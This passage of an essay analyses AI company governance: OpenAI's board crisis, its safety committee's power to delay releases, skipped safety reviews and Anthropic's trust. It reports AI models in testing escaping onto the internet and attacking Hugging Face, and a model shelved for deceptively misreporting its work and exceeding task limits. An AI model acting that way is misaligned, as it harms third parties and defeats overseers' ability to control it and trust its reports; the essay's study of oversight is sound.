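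On 20 November Microsoft said it would hire Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that included only one of those four directors.

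The directors had the legal power to choose who ran OpenAI, but they couldn't make researchers work for that person, and they depended on Microsoft for computers and money. Nobody therefore needed to dispute their power in court. Once the staff could leave together, the directors would have controlled an almost empty company if they reached no agreement. The same people would have built the same technology at Microsoft, which had no duty to follow OpenAI's mission.

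The employees were loyal, and they also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of the employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the company's collapse would probably have ended the sale.

The directors could have held out if they had been willing to let the company fail. Helen Toner, one of the directors, reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Zeuthen's rule implies that a board that believed this would have had little to lose and could have tolerated a high risk of a breakdown in negotiations. But Sutskever's signature showed that not all the directors believed it.

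OpenAI's board might have won more by threatening to dismiss Altman than by dismissing him. It could have demanded its own safety staff in exchange for keeping him. But a threat would have given him time to rally employees and investors, which may be why the board acted without warning.

The directors did win some concessions. Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and a law firm investigated Altman's dismissal. The firm concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

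A power to delay one product may be more useful than a power to dismiss the chief executive. Few employees would resign over a three-week delay, so directors could impose one without risking the whole company. The royal commission on the House of Lords similarly suggested in 2000 that peers might gain influence from a weaker power that they dared to use.

### Releases that skipped a joint safety board

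Some of the directors' distrust concerned an existing veto held by the joint Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI, which was supposed to approve important models before release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's approval. When a former OpenAI employee made this public in 2024, Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it.

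The journalist Keach Hagey described two more cases in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. He also told Mira Murati, then a senior executive, that OpenAI's lawyers had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the joint board's review. The company's top lawyer did not back this up when she checked with him. Releases that skipped the joint board came up again in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, against Altman and OpenAI.

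The Deployment Safety Board could block only models submitted to it, and the people who decided whether to submit a model also wanted to release it. Skipping the review seems to have had few consequences for them at first. By contrast, an American hospital that starts a drug trial without its review board's consent can lose its federal research funding, as Johns Hopkins learned when the government suspended its assurance.

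The consequence came later and was indirect. Directors who could not rely on what they heard about safety approvals had more reason to dismiss Altman, the chief executive. The law firm's investigation attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety, but both could have contributed if the directors thought Altman had misled them about safety reviews.

### Who decides on a release at OpenAI

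OpenAI has since built a more elaborate system around the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help to cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It divides the work as follows:

| Who | Role | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff | Assesses the danger and the safeguards, then recommends whether to release | The company's leaders appoint its members for a year at a time and can decide without it |
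| Chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | Makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk | The board of directors can reverse the decision |
| SSC | Reviews decisions and can demand reports | The framework leaves the power to reverse a decision with the full board |

OpenAI's framework says that its advisory group cannot "filibuster". The group therefore lacks the leverage that the European Parliament gained from the rule that ministers had to wait for its opinion. The framework also says the group should make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", a mild version of the proportionality test that courts apply to building permits.

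The SSC has more power than the framework gives it. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had "authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved", and the company's agreement with California's attorney general later that year secured the committee's power to halt a release. According to Not For Private Gain's (2026) critical review of how OpenAI was keeping its promises, the company had still not added that power to the framework by September 2026.

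### Two formal requests for delay

Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Soon after the agreement with the attorneys general, O'Brien asked him whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one (*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, 2025). Kolter said it could ask for delays until the company had dealt with particular risks, but declined to say whether it had, because its proceedings were confidential.

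He answered the question in May 2026, when he testified in the Musk trial. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that a board committee has slowed a leading AI company. It also shows the problem with counting only formal acts, since a list of refusals would include at most two delays and omit the "many" that resulted from questions.

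Asking for more data is a convenient way for a committee to gain leverage, because it doesn't have to accuse anyone of recklessness and managers can hardly object to giving directors information. If each week of delay costs the imaginary software company $5 million, a question that takes two weeks to answer costs it $10 million, which gives the company good reason to send a fuller file next time.

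Kolter's testimony did not specify which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what changed as a result. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked for delays only when managers already had doubts. There is no public record of a committee refusing a model just before a launch that the chief executive badly wanted, which would be a harder test.

### What the committee may not see

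Not For Private Gain found the testimony encouraging but doubted that the SSC could oversee OpenAI properly. All the SSC's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the board of the public benefit corporation (PBC), and OpenAI had until late October to name a second. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website.

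Aghion and Tirole's model of authority implies that the less the committee can find out about an AI model for itself, the more often the company's employees in effect decide. More staff would help the committee form its own view, which is particularly valuable when the committee and the employees want different things.

The committee also depends on other people inside OpenAI to assess dangers. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that did much of this work. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

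The attack on Hugging Face that summer showed the limits of the power to block releases. According to Not For Private Gain, models that OpenAI was training got onto the internet about two months before the company disclosed the attack in July. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to one of its own tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

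The company had not released these models, so the committee had no launch to halt. The 2025 agreement also gave the committee the right to approve the PBC's actions on safety, which might include restarting a test. But OpenAI has not published the contract that defines this right or explained what counts as a safety decision. It is also not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI did say the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack.

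The committee may have known nothing or may have objected in private, so it would be unfair to conclude that it failed. If it knew nothing, a stronger veto over releases would not have helped. It would have needed a rule requiring managers to report certain events within hours, and someone on duty to read the reports.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a system that begins earlier. It sets out separate precautions for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. If the committee sees the results of those reviews, it will have more chances to act before a model causes harm.

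The framework is another weakness. It requires OpenAI to stop further development when a model has "critical" hacking ability, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that its Astra model was the first to reach that level. Not For Private Gain complain that OpenAI had not yet added the matching safeguards to the framework and was improvising them. OpenAI could answer that it had slowed some of its work in August because of the risk, and that its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had explained why.

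Managers change the framework the same way they make other decisions, on the advisory group's recommendation. This resembles Meta's arrangement with its Oversight Board, which judges posts by rules that the company can rewrite. The SSC is better protected, because it can halt a release even if the model passes every test in the framework.

California enforces a narrower set of promises. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond what the law requires. Not For Private Gain calls the new document watered down, partly because it mostly covers models OpenAI releases, not those it uses internally. California can fine the company for breaking the newer document. If OpenAI breaks a promise that appears only in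 the older one, the committee may be the only body able to object.

### The letter from dismissed safety staff

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, published their letter to the SSC and two other bodies on 8 October 2026. They described the fear among their former colleagues and asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors in, avoid building models whose reasoning people cannot monitor, and set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups.

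OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no details. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), the company said the dismissals followed an investigation and that its work required "a high degree of trust".

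The three researchers gave different accounts of their cases. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had reported the mistake within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and said he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three denied leaking a story about Astra to the press.

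An outsider cannot tell who is right. A company that handles dangerous technology needs to protect its secrets, and employees who break the rules may sincerely believe they were serving safety. But even if the dismissals were justified, OpenAI's silence about the details may lead employees who don't know what the three did wrong to avoid harmless conversations too. That would deprive a committee without its own staff of information, because it relies on employees to tell it what managers leave out.

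The committee has no known power to reverse a dismissal, but it could still have some leverage, for example by asking for the investigation's findings before it reviewed the next model. That would be linkage, but the request would be reasonably related to the review, since the committee can't judge a model if the people who tested it are afraid to speak.

The people who wrote the letter feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. But OpenAI still included METR among its outside assessors in November.

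### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

Ten days before the letter, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within the limits of its task and whether it honestly reported what it had done.

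Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who is a manager and not a director, gave the public explanation. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI made it without any outside authority. The available accounts do not credit the SSC. Managers most likely stopped the model themselves, though the committee's confidentiality means that a private request from it cannot be ruled out.

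If managers did stop the release, the case shows that a company can cancel a valuable product without a board forcing it to. OpenAI cancelled it the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson reports that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful, because after the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, a deceptive model could have brought lawsuits or government intervention. The loss was also limited, because OpenAI said it would build later versions from the same underlying model.

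The case is poor evidence on whether boards matter. Managers may have acted because they expected the SSC to refuse the model, in which case the veto influenced them without being used, or they may have acted as they would have with no committee. Telling these apart would require knowing what managers said to each other before they decided, or comparing similar companies with and without such a committee.

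It also provides little evidence about the situation in which a veto is most useful, when managers want to release a model that the directors think is dangerous. Jackson objects that a company with strong financial reasons to release a model should not decide alone, however well it chose this time. A committee of the company's own directors only partly meets that objection, particularly if most of them also sit on the board of the business.

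### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has given an outside body power over its directors rather than over its products. According to Fortune's October 2026 article on the company's share structure, Anthropic's filing for a public share offering says its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. The trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic stock directly.

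The trust cannot block a model's release itself. That decision belongs to Anthropic's managers and directors. If the trustees thought a release was dangerous, they could press the directors they had elected to stop it, or replace them and hope the new directors would. The directors could overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This might work in a dispute that lasts months, but it would be slow if the release were due next week.

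Replacing directors would also expose Anthropic's trustees to some of the risk that OpenAI's board faced in 2023. Researchers could leave if they thought the trustees had acted unreasonably, and cloud suppliers and customers could become nervous. The trustees might still be able to hold out longer, since they own no shares that would fall in value during a standoff.

Fortune reports that the trust's power has no end date but that Anthropic can amend the arrangement. When the company introduced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees' leverage depends a lot on how hard it is to assemble that majority. If the founders and a few large investors could do it in a week, the trustees would have to be careful about using their power against them, but the trustees could be bolder if it took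 a long public campaign.

The trust's strength is that, before any dispute begins, it can choose directors who will take safety seriously. They might prevent many bad decisions without ever voting against the chief executive, but outsiders would see almost none of this influence.

### Does a veto change who gets appointed?

One argument against giving a board a veto is that the company will then appoint people who won't use it. A company can tolerate outspoken critics on a board that only advises, as Axon did for a few years. If the board can block a product worth billions, managers and investors have a much stronger reason to care who sits on it.

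In the extreme case, giving a board a veto does not change the number of products blocked. Suppose an advisory board of critics objects to 20 of a company's 100 products, and the company drops 5 of them. The company then gives the board a veto but appoints more lenient members, who refuse only 5. These may be different products, because the company probably chose the 5 it would lose least by dropping, while the lenient board could refuse the 5 that worried it most. A veto could therefore be worth having even if it led the company to appoint more lenient members.

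OpenAI's history offers some support for the argument. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman left the board within days. But they lost their seats after using a power they had held for years, so this is better evidence that companies punish directors for using a power than that they avoid appointing directors who might use it. The two directors who joined in July 2026 fit the argument better because of their business ties to OpenAI, but the company may have wanted them for their experience running large firms.

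The SSC became more independent of management as it gained power. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations, and Altman was one of its four members. That September, OpenAI gave it the authority to delay releases, and Altman left. Kolter, an academic who had joined the board a month earlier, became the chair. But OpenAI may have been willing to give the committee this authority because it trusted the people who would hold it.

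Appointments also matter on bodies without a veto. The FDA's panel on peptides could only advise, and officials still chose members who had promoted the drugs. Whatever a board's powers, the people it reviews should perhaps not choose its members. The 2025 agreement only partly prevents this. It requires two directors who sit solely on the nonprofit's board, but OpenAI's directors choose them. Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, which protects them from management but could let a narrow group perpetuate itself.

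### Rivals and a public share offering

A board's leverage will also depend on the company's circumstances. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and its rivals release new models every few weeks. A board can demand no more than the company would lose by waiting or by bypassing the board, whichever is less, and these pressures affect both losses.

In the earlier example, the software company would lose $60 million by waiting 12 weeks for its board to relent, or $25 million by replacing it, so the board could demand at most $25 million. Now suppose a rival launches a similar product and the cost of delay doubles from $5 million to $10 million a week, so that waiting would cost $120 million. If replacing the board still costs $25 million, the board can still demand no more than that, and managers have even more to gain from replacing it. If the replacement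 takes three weeks of delay, as it did in the example, its cost also rises, but only to $40 million.

A rival's release can weaken the board in another way. If hospitals can already buy an equally dangerous product elsewhere, refusing the company's version protects fewer patients. On the earlier 0-to-10 scale of safeguards, the board was indifferent between no release and a release at 5. With the rival's product on sale, it might accept a release at 4.

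OpenAI's framework says that if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. A committee could use these conditions to resist a general argument that OpenAI should lower its safeguards because its competitors have. The conditions would be less useful if managers alone judged whether they were met.

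Shared rules would deal with the problem more directly. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed a starting point for common safety standards. If every developer had to wait for the same tests, a delay would send fewer customers to rivals, and managers would have less reason to fight a committee that asked for a delay.

A share offering mainly raises the cost of bypassing the board. A company that abolished its safety committee a month before selling shares would have to explain why to investors and perhaps to the attorneys general. If that raised the cost of replacing the software company's board from $40 million to $90 million, the ceiling would rise to $90 million. The board would have more leverage in the weeks before the offering than at almost any other time.

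Before a share offering, the committee would probably do best to ask for something that lasts, such as a permanent staff or a right to hear about serious incidents within a day. Replacing the board may become easier again once the company has sold its shares, and a promise to delay one model will soon be worthless. Asking for too much is also risky, because directors who want the offering to succeed may decide that the company should weaken the committee well before the next one.

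Managers who expect trouble can also rewrite the company's rules a year before the offering, when fewer people are watching, and then present investors with a weaker committee as a settled fact. This is a good reason to ask OpenAI, as Not For Private Gain does, to confirm now that the SSC's contractual rights will survive a public offering. If OpenAI then described those rights in its offering documents but quietly ignored them, shareholders as well as California could sue.
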